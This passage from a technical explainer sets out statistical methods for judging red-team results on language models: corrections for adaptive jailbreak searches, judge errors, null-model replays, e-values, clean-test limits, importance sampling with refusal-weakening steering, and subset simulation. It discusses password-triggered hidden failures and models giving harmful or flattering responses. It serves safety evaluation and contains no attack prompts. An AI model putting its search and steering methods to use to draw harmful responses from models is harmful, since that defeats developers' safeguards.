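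Rosenfeld, the physicist who surveyed unconfirmed particles in 1968, wrote that a bump below about five standard deviations was "only a call for a repeat of the experiment". Grosso and colleagues recommend a similar two-stage procedure, in which an open-ended search flags anomalies at three standard deviations after correction, and a targeted analysis of fresh data has to reach five. Splitting a fixed dataset this way substantially reduces physicists' power to detect a signal, but a red team can usually collect fresh data by sampling more responses.

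### A weight for every possible prompt

Sometimes the tester cannot get new responses, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model and only the logs remain. The tester can then use a union bound over all possible prompts, provided that the bound gives some prompts more weight than others.

Before testing, the tester gives every possible prompt x a weight w(x), with the weights adding up to at most 1. A result counts as significant only if the prompt's local p-value, p(x), is at most 0.05·w(x). To see why this works, imagine that the target had already answered every possible prompt ten times and that the search merely uncovers some of the answers. Under the null hypothesis,

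P(at least one x has p(x) ≤ 0.05·w(x)) ≤ Σ 0.05·w(x) ≤ 0.05

The sum includes prompts that nobody tried, so the guarantee holds for any search, even one that nobody can reconstruct. The tester can also count the responses that guided the search, but must fix the number of responses per prompt in advance.

A language model can supply the weights, since it assigns a probability to every text and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Suppose it gives a 20-token prompt an average of 3 bits per token, which means that it typically gives the next token a probability of 1/8. The weight is then 2⁻⁶⁰, and the local p-value must be at most

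0.05 × 2⁻⁶⁰ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻²⁰

Ten responses can be enough to meet this requirement. If the judge flags harmless responses 1% of the time, the probability of ten flags in ten independent harmless responses is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A prompt that works only half the time can also pass, with 14 flags in 28 responses. The table gives the number of consecutive flags needed for other prompts.

| Prompt | Total bits | Required local p-value | Flags in a row, null rate 1% | Flags in a row, null rate 5% |
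|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens at 3 bits each | 60 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10 | 15 |
| 20 tokens at 6 bits each | 120 | 4 × 10⁻³⁸ | 19 | 29 |
| 100 tokens at 3 bits each | 300 | 2 × 10⁻⁹² | 46 | 71 |
| 20 tokens, all strings weighted equally | 312 | 5 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | 48 | 74 |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so gibberish gets the same weight as English. Even then, 48 responses are enough, because the p-value shrinks exponentially with the number of consecutive flags.

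Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, weighted prompts by their probability under a language model in a related problem. They searched for text prompts that turn CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, into an image classifier, and wanted an upper limit on its error on new images. Treating all token strings equally adds a penalty to this limit that grows with the prompt's length times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They replaced that penalty with the negative logarithm of the prompt's probability under the language model. For ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, their limit was 32%, within six percentage points of the actual error. One version of their search also favored probable prompts, and a red team could do the same to make its findings easier to confirm.

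Weights from an ordinary language model suit readable prompts, but attacks such as GCG often produce strings that look like noise. The tester can give half of the total weight to a language model and spread the other half equally over all token strings, which adds at most one bit to the correction for either kind of prompt. The weights can also be learned from data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies more informative weights for small datasets and notes that learning weights generally requires data separate from those used in the test. A red team could therefore train its weighting model on jailbreaks from earlier campaigns. If it chose the weights after the search, it could give the winning prompt a weight of 1 and avoid the correction.

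When new responses are available, fresh confirmation needs far fewer responses than the weighted bound. The weighted bound, however, keeps the chance of reporting any false finding at or below 5%, no matter how many prompts pass.

### A judge that always misreads the response

Neither method protects against a persistent judge error. Suppose the target answers the winning prompt with a harmless story that the judge always mistakes for instructions. The judge flags all ten new responses, the calculated p-value is 10⁻²⁰, and the prompt passes both tests.

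The error is in using the average null rate of 1% for a prompt whose own null rate is 100%. If the judge misreads every response to one harmless prompt in 100 and none to the rest, a harmless prompt chosen in advance has a 1% chance of being flagged ten times out of ten, and more repeats cannot reduce that chance.

An adaptive search makes the problem worse because it looks for whatever the judge rewards. *REPRO* (2026), which covers another automated red-teaming method, describes a check that found no false positives. However, the check could not set an upper limit on the share of false discoveries, because the judge being checked had also steered the search. A person should therefore read the responses, or the tester should use a judge that took no part in the search and is unlikely to make the same errors.

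### Replaying the search

Another way to allow for persistent errors is to repeat the whole search on a null model, a model without the failure in question. The tester uses the same search program, budget, judge and stopping rule, and records the highest score from each repeat. The tester then compares the maxima as for reruns of a fixed prompt list, so a result at the 5% level requires at least 19 repeats. In the example with 20 slots, every repeat would reach the same harmless peak, so the target's score would not stand out.

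The tester needs to repeat the search on the null model, not just resend the prompts the original search found. Those prompts are tuned to the target, so an equally flawed null model might resist them and look safer than it is. If the team ran several search programs and kept the best result, each repeat has to include all of them.

Grosso and colleagues call the equivalent procedure in physics the gold standard when it is feasible, because it accounts for any selection, however complicated, and uses all the data. But it takes a lot of computation, because the analyst has to retrain the machine-learning model on every simulated dataset. A red team that replays a 10,000-response search 19 times has to generate 190,000 responses.

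Each replay also has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no information shared between runs. This is hard with human testers, who remember what worked. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial, not 100. The judge also has to stay the same across replays. *CART* combined seven probe-writing models with seven judges, for 49 searches of one target. Because each judge's feedback changed the later probes, the differences between searches reflect both how strictly the judges score and how they influenced which probes were sent.

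Replays also show how informative a successful search is. Kaur uses two probabilities, that the procedure finds a failure in a model with elevated risk and that it finds one in an acceptable model. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the odds rise ninefold, but if they are 90% and 85%, the odds barely change. The attack success rate measures only how often the search succeeds, not this ratio. Kaur considers the second probability harder to estimate. If none of 19 replays succeeds, for example, it could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

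### What makes a credible null model?

A program that always returns the same refusal is a poor null model, although it is certainly harmless. The judge has nothing to misread and the search has no feedback to follow, so almost any real model would look dangerous by comparison.

The target's predecessor produces more realistic responses, but, as with any reference model, replays on it cannot reveal failures that the two models share.

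To test the judge-error null, the tester needs harmless responses that vary as much as the target's do. These could come from a model that has the target's style but lacks the dangerous knowledge, so that it sometimes appears to comply but gives useless instructions. People would have to check a sample of its highest-scoring responses to confirm that they are harmless. If the model's style differs from the target's, the judge may make different errors, and the replays will not measure the errors it makes on the target's responses. Grosso and colleagues give a similar warning about simulated particle collisions. The calibration is only as good as the model of the background, and physicists often have to adjust their simulations to real data.

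### Searching until something works

The p-values for fresh confirmation were calculated for a number of responses fixed in advance. If the tester instead recalculates the p-value after every new response and stops as soon as it is 5% or less, the chance of a false finding grows with the number of responses. When the judge flags 1% of harmless responses, that chance is 4.9% by the fifth response, 8.3% by the 35th and 10.9% by the 82nd, and it approaches 100% if the tester continues indefinitely.

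Grosso and colleagues call this the "look-elsewhen" effect. They note that the highest significance reached over n observations grows only like √(2 log log n), so the effect is small for physicists who require five standard deviations. It matters much more at the 5% level.

E-values avoid the problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. It is like the money a gambler has after betting one unit against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the null is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null because a gambler rarely wins much at those odds.

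To test whether the judge flags more than 1% of a prompt's responses, the tester can bet on a flag rate of 50%. Each flagged response multiplies the tester's money by 0.5/0.01, or 50, and each unflagged one by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.505 = 1, and if the true rate is lower, the average is below 1. A tester who starts with one unit has about 1.6 units after five unflagged responses and then one flagged response, and about 82 after a second flag.

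The tester may stop and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the total reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 under the null is at most 1/20, or 5%. The proof uses the optional stopping theorem, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states for this setting: under the null, the gambler's average final total is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 and this happens with probability P, the average is at least 20P, so P is at most 1/20.

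The guarantee holds even when the reason for stopping has nothing to do with the data. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) gives the example of stopping because your boss tells you to. It also explains that testers can multiply e-values from successive trials even if the first result led them to run the second. Fisher's method of combining p-values is not valid in that case.

This method loses some power. In the example, the true chance of a false finding is about 2.2%, not 5%, mainly because the total passes 20 without equalling it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice, but it is clearly less tight when single responses change the total this much. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds for testers who commit to a maximum number of responses. They can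 still stop earlier, but continuing beyond the maximum may invalidate the error rate.

The bet also has to suit the failure rate. If the judge really flags 5% of responses, a gambler who bets on 50% will usually lose almost everything. If the gambler bets on 5%, the money grows, but it takes about 73 to 112 responses on average to reach 20.

### Betting during an adaptive search

A tester can also change prompts between bets. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states that a running product is valid if, given everything observed so far, the next multiplier averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. This condition holds if the judge flags the next harmless response at most 1% of the time, whichever prompt the tester chooses, but not if the search has found a topic on which the judge is always wrong.

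The tester can explore without betting, which leaves the total at 1, and start betting once a prompt looks promising. The bets then test that prompt on new runs, and the number of runs need not be fixed in advance. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality alone does not justify changing later experiments. The inequality applies to one betting process that the tester may stop or continue, so a tester who changes prompts must check that the condition on the multipliers still holds.

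E-values can also replace the p-values in the weighted bound. A weighted average of the e-values in a search is also an e-value, however they depend on each other, as long as the weights were fixed in advance. The highest e-value in the search does not qualify. For the 60-bit prompt, the e-value has to reach 20 × 2⁶⁰, which takes 12 consecutive flags with the 50% bet. This is two more than with a fixed sample of ten, but the tester doesn't have to choose the number of responses beforehand. Grosso and colleagues point out that analysts who fix the weights also have to state what they mean by "elsewhere".

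### Reusing held-out data

A tester who wants to check hundreds of ideas, using each result to choose the next, needs a lot of fresh data to confirm the results. Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem with a holdout set, which is data they set aside to check a finished model. If they keep adjusting the model after each check, it gradually adapts to the holdout set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method called Thresholdout, which limits what each check against held-out data reveals. It builds on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began the formal study of the problem. In a red-team version of Thresholdout, the tester develops attack templates on one set of goals and keeps a second set hidden. For each template, a program compares the success rates on the two sets.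 If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the rate on the first set, so the tester learns almost nothing about the hidden goals. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning rates.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means that no single hidden goal can change the probabilities of the answers much. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of hidden goals needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of templates, but the constants are large. To measure 1,000 templates to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one, their theorem requires about 1.7 million hidden goals. A standard bound requires only 530 goals if the templates are fixed in advance, or 530,000 if each template gets a new set. The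 theorem guarantees that Thresholdout needs fewer goals than new sets would only for much longer searches. For a million templates, it requires about 2.8 million goals instead of nearly 900 million. Thresholdout may work with far fewer in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

A second approach counts the possible sequences of answers. If a tester has received ten yes-or-no answers about the hidden data, there are 1,024 possible sequences, each of which could have led to a different final test. Dwork and colleagues apply the union bound to these sequences, so the final test needs a p-value of at most 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Fewer sequences are possible if yes answers are rare. If the tester stops at the first yes, every earlier answer was no, so the hidden data had no influence on the order of the tests and the tester only has to correct for the number of tests.

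The same reasoning applies to a second judge that the search never uses. Suppose this judge consistently and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the first judge's errors, and the tester submits candidates until it flags one. The tester can submit at most five candidates while keeping the chance of a false confirmation below 5%. If the two judges share errors, as many automated judges seem to, the chance can exceed 5% even with five candidates.

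## What can be concluded when the search finds no failure?

Suppose people read all 10,000 responses in the running example, including the one that scored 4.0, and agree that all are harmless. There is no failure for a p-value to assess, but the tester can still ask how often the target could fail and yet pass a test of this size.

### The limit after a clean test

Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently from some population, and the target fails on a share p of that population. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

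upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this limit is −log 0.05, rounded up slightly. For 10,000 independent prompts, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true failure rate were higher, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.03%, because that probability would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

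*From Deferral to Learning* (2025), a paper on passing questions from cheaper to more expensive models, derives this formula as a special case of a limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The general version also covers tests that find failures. For example, one failure in 10,000 prompts raises the upper limit to 0.047%. When a test finds no failures, the lower limit is always zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so the test cannot show whether failure is rare or impossible.

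If users send a million prompts a day from the same population, a failure rate of 0.03% means 300 failures a day, and the clean test doesn't rule this out. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes about three million test prompts without a failure.

If an automated judge reads the responses instead of a person, the limit applies only to failures that the judge flags. To get a limit on all failures, the tester has to divide it by the judge's true-positive rate. The JailbreakBench judge caught 75% of real failures in the earlier comparison, so 10,000 responses with none flagged would give a limit of 0.04%. The Qwen judge caught only 3%, so the same result from it would give a limit of 1%.

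The developer also must not have used the test prompts to improve the target. If a first test finds failures and the developer fixes them, a clean rerun of the same prompts mainly shows that the fixes work on those prompts. To deal with this problem in models that screen requests for attacks, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses one set of examples to generate candidate instructions and a separate set to choose among them and calculate the limit on missed attacks. Choosing among candidates requires a correction too. If a developer tries 20 versions of a safeguard on the same n prompts and keeps one that lets nothing through, the union bound raises the limit from 3/n to 6/n.

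### Why correlation weakens a clean result

The limit of 0.03% assumes 10,000 independent prompts. If the 500 requests are a random sample but the 20 paraphrases of each request always pass or fail together, the test amounts to 500 independent trials, and the limit is about 0.6%, 20 times as high.

If the families are independent draws, 0.6% is a safe limit no matter how the paraphrases depend on each other, because testing all 20 paraphrases in a family is at least as likely to reveal a failure as testing any one of them. The table shows some cases in between, assuming that each family's failure rate is drawn from a Beta distribution.

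| Correlation between verdicts in a family | 95% upper limit after 10,000 clean responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.055% |
| 0.5 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.6% |

Correlation between paraphrases makes a high maximum score more surprising, but it makes finding no failure less informative. If the paraphrases are effectively one prompt, the global p-value of the 4.0 score falls from 27% to 1.6%, but the test also has fewer separate chances to catch a failure. A tester who doesn't know how similar the paraphrases are should therefore treat them as independent when assessing a high score, and as copies of one prompt when reporting that no failure was found.

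Claims about individual requests are much weaker. Even if the 20 paraphrases are independent draws from all the ways of asking for one thing, 20 clean responses show only that the failure rate for that request is at most 14%. To make the claim for all 500 requests at once, the tester has to correct for setting 500 limits, which raises each one to 37%.

### Choosing a reference distribution

All these limits depend on the population from which the tester drew the prompts. If the tester wrote 500 requests that seemed important, there is no such population, and the 0.6% limit doesn't apply to anything outside the test. A reference distribution solves this by specifying how to draw a prompt, so anyone can draw more.

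*BEAVER* (2025) uses a simple distribution of prompts. It pairs a request with an adversarial system prompt (standing instructions that the target reads first), chosen with equal probability from a bank of 100 to 200 per request. For each prompt, its verifier calculates bounds that hold with certainty, without sampling responses, and uses them to decide whether to class the prompt as risky. A Clopper–Pearson interval then covers the share of prompts in the distribution that the verifier would class as risky. The lower end of this interval is also a valid lower limit on the true share. Interpreting a clean result requires the upper end, however, which could be too low if the verifier misses some risky prompts.

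Harmful behaviour often develops over several turns, so a reference distribution can also cover whole conversations. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a framework called C3LLM, which uses a graph whose nodes are prompts and whose edges join prompts with related meanings. The weakest simulated attacker picks prompts independently, a stronger one follows a path through the graph, and the strongest chooses each step based on the conversation so far, steering towards a harmful request. A ChatGPT-based judge decides whether each conversation ends in a catastrophic response, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives upper and lower limits on the probability of that outcome.

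Under one of these distributions, the lower limit for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime was over 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did better than the other models, and Nova Premier did so largely because its built-in guardrails often blocked unsafe content. The limits can be valid even for the strongest attacker, as long as each conversation is drawn independently and counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. But they don't correct for the judge's errors, and they apply only to attackers who move around the graph as specified.

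### A low failure rate does not limit the worst case

Without further assumptions, no finite test can bound the worst case over the prompts it leaves out. Two models could give identical responses to every prompt except one, which contains a secret password and which only the second model answers with working instructions for an attack. Unless the tester happens to send that prompt, both models produce the same results, and no calculation based on those results can show which model the tester has.

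A target with a low failure rate can still fail on an enormous number of prompts. If the roughly 10³⁴ meaningful 20-token prompts estimated earlier were all equally likely, a target with a failure rate of 0.03% would fail on about 3 × 10³⁰ of them, and an attacker needs to find only one.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests connecting the two claims with a reference distribution "wide enough" to give every possible input at least a little probability. If the target fails on a certain prompt, the total failure probability is at least the probability of that prompt. An upper limit on the total below that prompt's probability would therefore rule out the failure.

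Plain testing cannot reach such a limit. The 60-bit prompt in the previous section had a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ under a language model, so ruling out a failure on it would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ tests without a failure. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 110 years.

Alternatively, the tester can make an assumption about the target's structure. For example, if the tester knew how much the score could change between neighbouring inputs, testing closely spaced inputs would also put bounds on the scores of the untested inputs between them.

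### CLEVER and gradient masking

Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mistake one object for another. A successful attack shows only that the smallest change that works is no larger than the one it found, whereas a guarantee requires a size below which no change works. In 2018, researchers tried to estimate this limit using extreme-value theory.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived one from the classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its score for the attacker's chosen class. The gradient measures how steeply the margin changes as the image changes. If the margin is 2 and its slope is never more than 4 anywhere near the image, then a change of less than 0.5 cannot bring the margin to zero. In general,

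safe distance = margin / steepest slope

The formula is exact, but nobody can check the slope at every point. The CLEVER method samples 1,024 random points around the image, records the steepest slope, and repeats this 500 times. The highest of these 500 slopes is usually below the true maximum, so CLEVER fits a Weibull-type distribution to them and uses its upper endpoint as the estimate of the true maximum.

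A goodness-of-fit test rejected the Weibull form for almost none of the images. But such a test mostly measures how well the curve fits the sampled slopes, while the guarantee depends on the steepest slope, which the sampling may have missed.

Attacks provided a stricter check, because a CLEVER score is not a true lower limit for an image if an attack succeeds with a smaller change. For the Inception-v3 classifier, this happened for 15% to 25% of images with one attack and distance measure, depending on the target class. For two other large classifiers, it happened for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the successful changes were only a fairly small amount below the Inception-v3 scores. On one small network, however, the average score for the easiest target class was 0.60, while the attack needed an average change of only 0.26.

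Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Some defences cause gradient masking, which hides the slopes an attacker would use. Suppose the classifier first rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a few levels. The margin is then flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Randomly sampled slopes are all zero, so the image looks perfectly safe, although a small change could still carry it across one of the jumps.

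Weng and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They intended CLEVER for designers who know how their own network works and can therefore calculate the slopes as if the rounding step were absent. They tested this on a large classifier with two defences, rounding and JPEG compression. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.36 without a defence, 0.26 with rounding and 0.28 with compression, so neither defence made the classifier look safer.

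This answers the objection about masking when the designer knows which step causes the masking. A steep region that the sampling missed would still make the score too high, so the more general objection remains. A red team makes a similar assumption if it fits a curve to the highest scores and treats the endpoint as the worst possible response, but the scores of ordinary prompts don't show what the model does after it receives the password.

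### Importance sampling

If failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary test, a tester can deliberately sample where they are more common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of x under the reference distribution, q(x) its probability under the distribution that the tester actually samples from, and h(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

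failure probability = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The tester draws x₁, …, xₙ from q and calculates

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

A failure has a weight below 1 if it is more likely under q than under p. For example, suppose failures have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under p and 1 in 2 under q, with each failure 5,000 times more likely under q. Among 500 samples from q, about 250 fail, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated failure probability under p is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Sampling directly from p would take five million samples to reach the same precision, and 500 samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

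In practice, q makes some failures much more likely than others, and the weights vary. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can. But if q almost never produces a kind of failure that is fairly common under p, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low, and the error will not be visible in the sample.

This work on language models began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input makes a small model rank a particular token as the most likely to come next, using models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as strings of English words or computer code. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with about four billion samples. Each estimation method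 could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain random sampling in which the token never ranked first would have given an upper limit of about 1 in 22,000, which is higher than any of the true probabilities.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling. One changes the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it tends to favour the target token. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, choosing its steps much as the GCG attack does, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Both beat plain sampling, and according to ARC, the first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. However, partly because many estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring the methods, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a red team would not have.

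Both methods also have to find at least one failure. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. An importance-sampling estimate of zero therefore shows only that the search didn't find a failure.

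Wu and Hilton tried to work around this by modelling the target's internal activations. Their main method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial activations, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the sampled inputs did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

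*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which continues this work with adaptive sampling of activations, also warns that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. An attack can find a failure, but without the ratio p(x)/q(x) we don't know how much weight to give it in the estimate.

### Rare responses to one query

A prompt that got a harmless response may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured this by sending 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

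Part of the rise could come from judge errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, independently each time, would find at least one false success for 63% of requests. The judge seems to have done better than that on Olmo's responses, since evenly spread errors at a rate of 2 in 100,000 would account for the entire Olmo figure. Its error rate on the other models may differ.

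To avoid drawing 10,000 samples, the researchers applied importance sampling to the responses, so x is now a response to a fixed prompt. For q, they used an unsafe version of the target, which they made by steering. This means they added a fixed direction to the model's activations as it wrote, to weaken its tendency to refuse. Stronger steering produces more failures but also moves the unsafe version further from the target, so the importance weights vary more. The researchers therefore mixed the two models' token probabilities, or switched back to the target after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

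The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. This reduction is much smaller than the 10,000-fold one in the idealized example because uneven weights make the estimates less precise. The method also worked for estimating the probability of flattery and made-up facts in response to ordinary questions.

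Estimates for the rarest failures are unverified. The brute-force comparison used 10,000 samples per request, and the researchers left out requests for which it found no failures. Some of their published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far too small to check with 10,000 samples. Finding no failures in that many samples is consistent with a rate of 5 in a trillion, but also with a rate 60 million times higher.

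Rewording also changed the probabilities greatly. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated probability of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in a million, but 19% for one paraphrase. That was the highest of 25 estimates, so luck may have exaggerated it, but plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates do produce harmful responses sooner. Because the probabilities differ between paraphrases like these, the limit after a clean test in the running example should be somewhat below 0.6%.

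In another experiment, the researchers used estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest probability among the rest, with good results. They describe the split as random, so nearly every request probably had paraphrases in both parts. The experiment therefore tests predictions for new wordings more than for new requests.

The method needs access to the target's weights, and any errors the judge makes affect its estimate. If the judge misses a certain kind of harmful response, the estimate omits that kind no matter how many samples the tester draws.

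### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate how often structures fail, reaches rare events in stages. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(score ≥ u) = P(score ≥ u₁) × P(score ≥ u₂, given score ≥ u₁) × … × P(score ≥ u, given score ≥ uₘ)

This can give the local p-value of an extreme score when the tester doesn't know how the judge's errors are distributed. Suppose the tester has a null model that gives only harmless responses and wants to know how often a random prompt from the reference distribution would score 4.0 or higher on it.

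The tester starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets the first threshold so that the top 100 reach it. Each of those 100 then starts a Markov chain, a sequence in which every prompt is a small random change to the one before. If a changed prompt scores below the threshold, the chain repeats the previous prompt instead. A further rule keeps the prompts in line with the reference distribution. Nine steps per chain bring the total back to 1,000 prompts, all above the first threshold, and the tester sets the next threshold at their top tenth. If the scores are in fact standard normal, the stages look like this:

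| Prompts come from | Next threshold | Share that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reference distribution | 1.28 | 10% |
| Scores of at least 1.28 | 2.33 | 10% |
| Scores of at least 2.33 | 3.09 | 10% |
| Scores of at least 3.09 | 3.72 | 10% |
| Scores of at least 3.72 | 4.0 | 32% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the four levels by the final share gives 0.1⁴ × 0.317, or 3.17 in 100,000, which is the local p-value in the running example. This takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 responses, while plain sampling would need about 315,000 to find ten scores that high. With 10,000 independent prompts, this local p-value again gives a global p-value of 27%.

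If the prompts within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 20% of the estimate, and the global p-value would be between about 22% and 32%. But neighbouring prompts in a chain are similar, so they provide less information. In the extreme case where the ten prompts in each chain are practically identical, each later stage has only 100 separate observations. The standard error then rises to about 55%, and the p-value range widens to between 13% and 39%. Even that range is too narrow if many chains in the last stages descend from the same few early prompts. The safest check is to repeat the whole procedure from new random prompts and see how much the results vary.

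The method also requires similar prompts to get similar scores. If the judge's errors were independent each time, only one changed prompt in 10,000 would reach 3.72 in the last stage, so almost no chain would move. In that case, the tester would do better to measure the judge's errors directly. A failure triggered by a password causes a similar problem, because the score doesn't rise gradually toward it.

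### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applied subset simulation to ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only prompts and responses. The study used it to look for responses that waste computing power by running to at least 20,000 tokens or by repeating themselves almost endlessly. Length and repetition are easy to measure without an AI judge, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with noisy scores for harmfulness.

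Small random changes are hard to define for text, so RARETRAP draws 200 normally distributed numbers and converts them into 40 tokens, using the embeddings of a second model, the surrogate. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens. This procedure also defines the reference distribution, since every prompt has a definite probability of being produced from random numbers.

If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused the behaviour, the researchers stopped and reported that share. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. The rarest cases took 3,700 responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with medium reasoning effort, the researchers lowered the target length to 6,000 tokens. The thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243, and 23.3% of the last set reached 6,000. Each threshold contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300.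 At that rate, a plain test with 3,700 prompts would find no such response about 42% of the time.

The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B gave overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Both figures are correct, because the two surrogates define different populations of prompts. The paper therefore recommends using the same surrogate to compare models, and says that the probabilities do not estimate how often users will see overlong responses. With the small Qwen surrogate, the ten open models gave overlong responses to between 0.13% and 100% of prompts.

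In four settings, the researchers compared the average of five runs with plain sampling, and each average fell within the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

Tied scores can also bias the estimates, as the paper acknowledges. In one additional test, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row. A red team would often have this problem with a judge that gives whole-number ratings. If 40% of the prompts reach the next threshold because many share the same rating, multiplying by 0.1 makes the estimate four times too low. The tester should instead multiply by the share that reached the threshold. If more than 90% of responses are refusals and every refusal gets the lowest rating, the first threshold is that rating. Every prompt then meets the threshold, so it does not guide the chains toward higher ratings.

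## Can the worst result of a much larger test be forecast from a small one?

A test of 10,000 prompts may find no failures even though some would occur among the billions of prompts that users will send. Importance sampling and subset simulation address this by making rare failures more common during the test. A tester can instead forecast from near misses by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure, estimating how fast the highest measurements rise as the number of prompts grows, and extending that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

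### A line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to a given query shows the behaviour. A query with a p of 1% usually gets a harmless response, so a test that samples it once will probably miss the danger. Measuring p itself shows how close the query is to working. They convert p into a score:

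ψ = −log(−log p)

ψ rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. A p of 1% corresponds to a ψ of −1.53, 37% to 0 and 99% to 4.6.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. A straight line here means an exponential tail, which belongs to the Gumbel type among the three limit types.

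The forecast for n queries is Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

To find a and b, the tester takes the ten highest of the m scores in the evaluation, treats the i-th highest as the score that a share i/(m + 1) of queries exceed, and fits the line by ordinary least squares. With 1,000 queries, the ten points cover shares from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, so forecasts for rarer scores are extrapolation.

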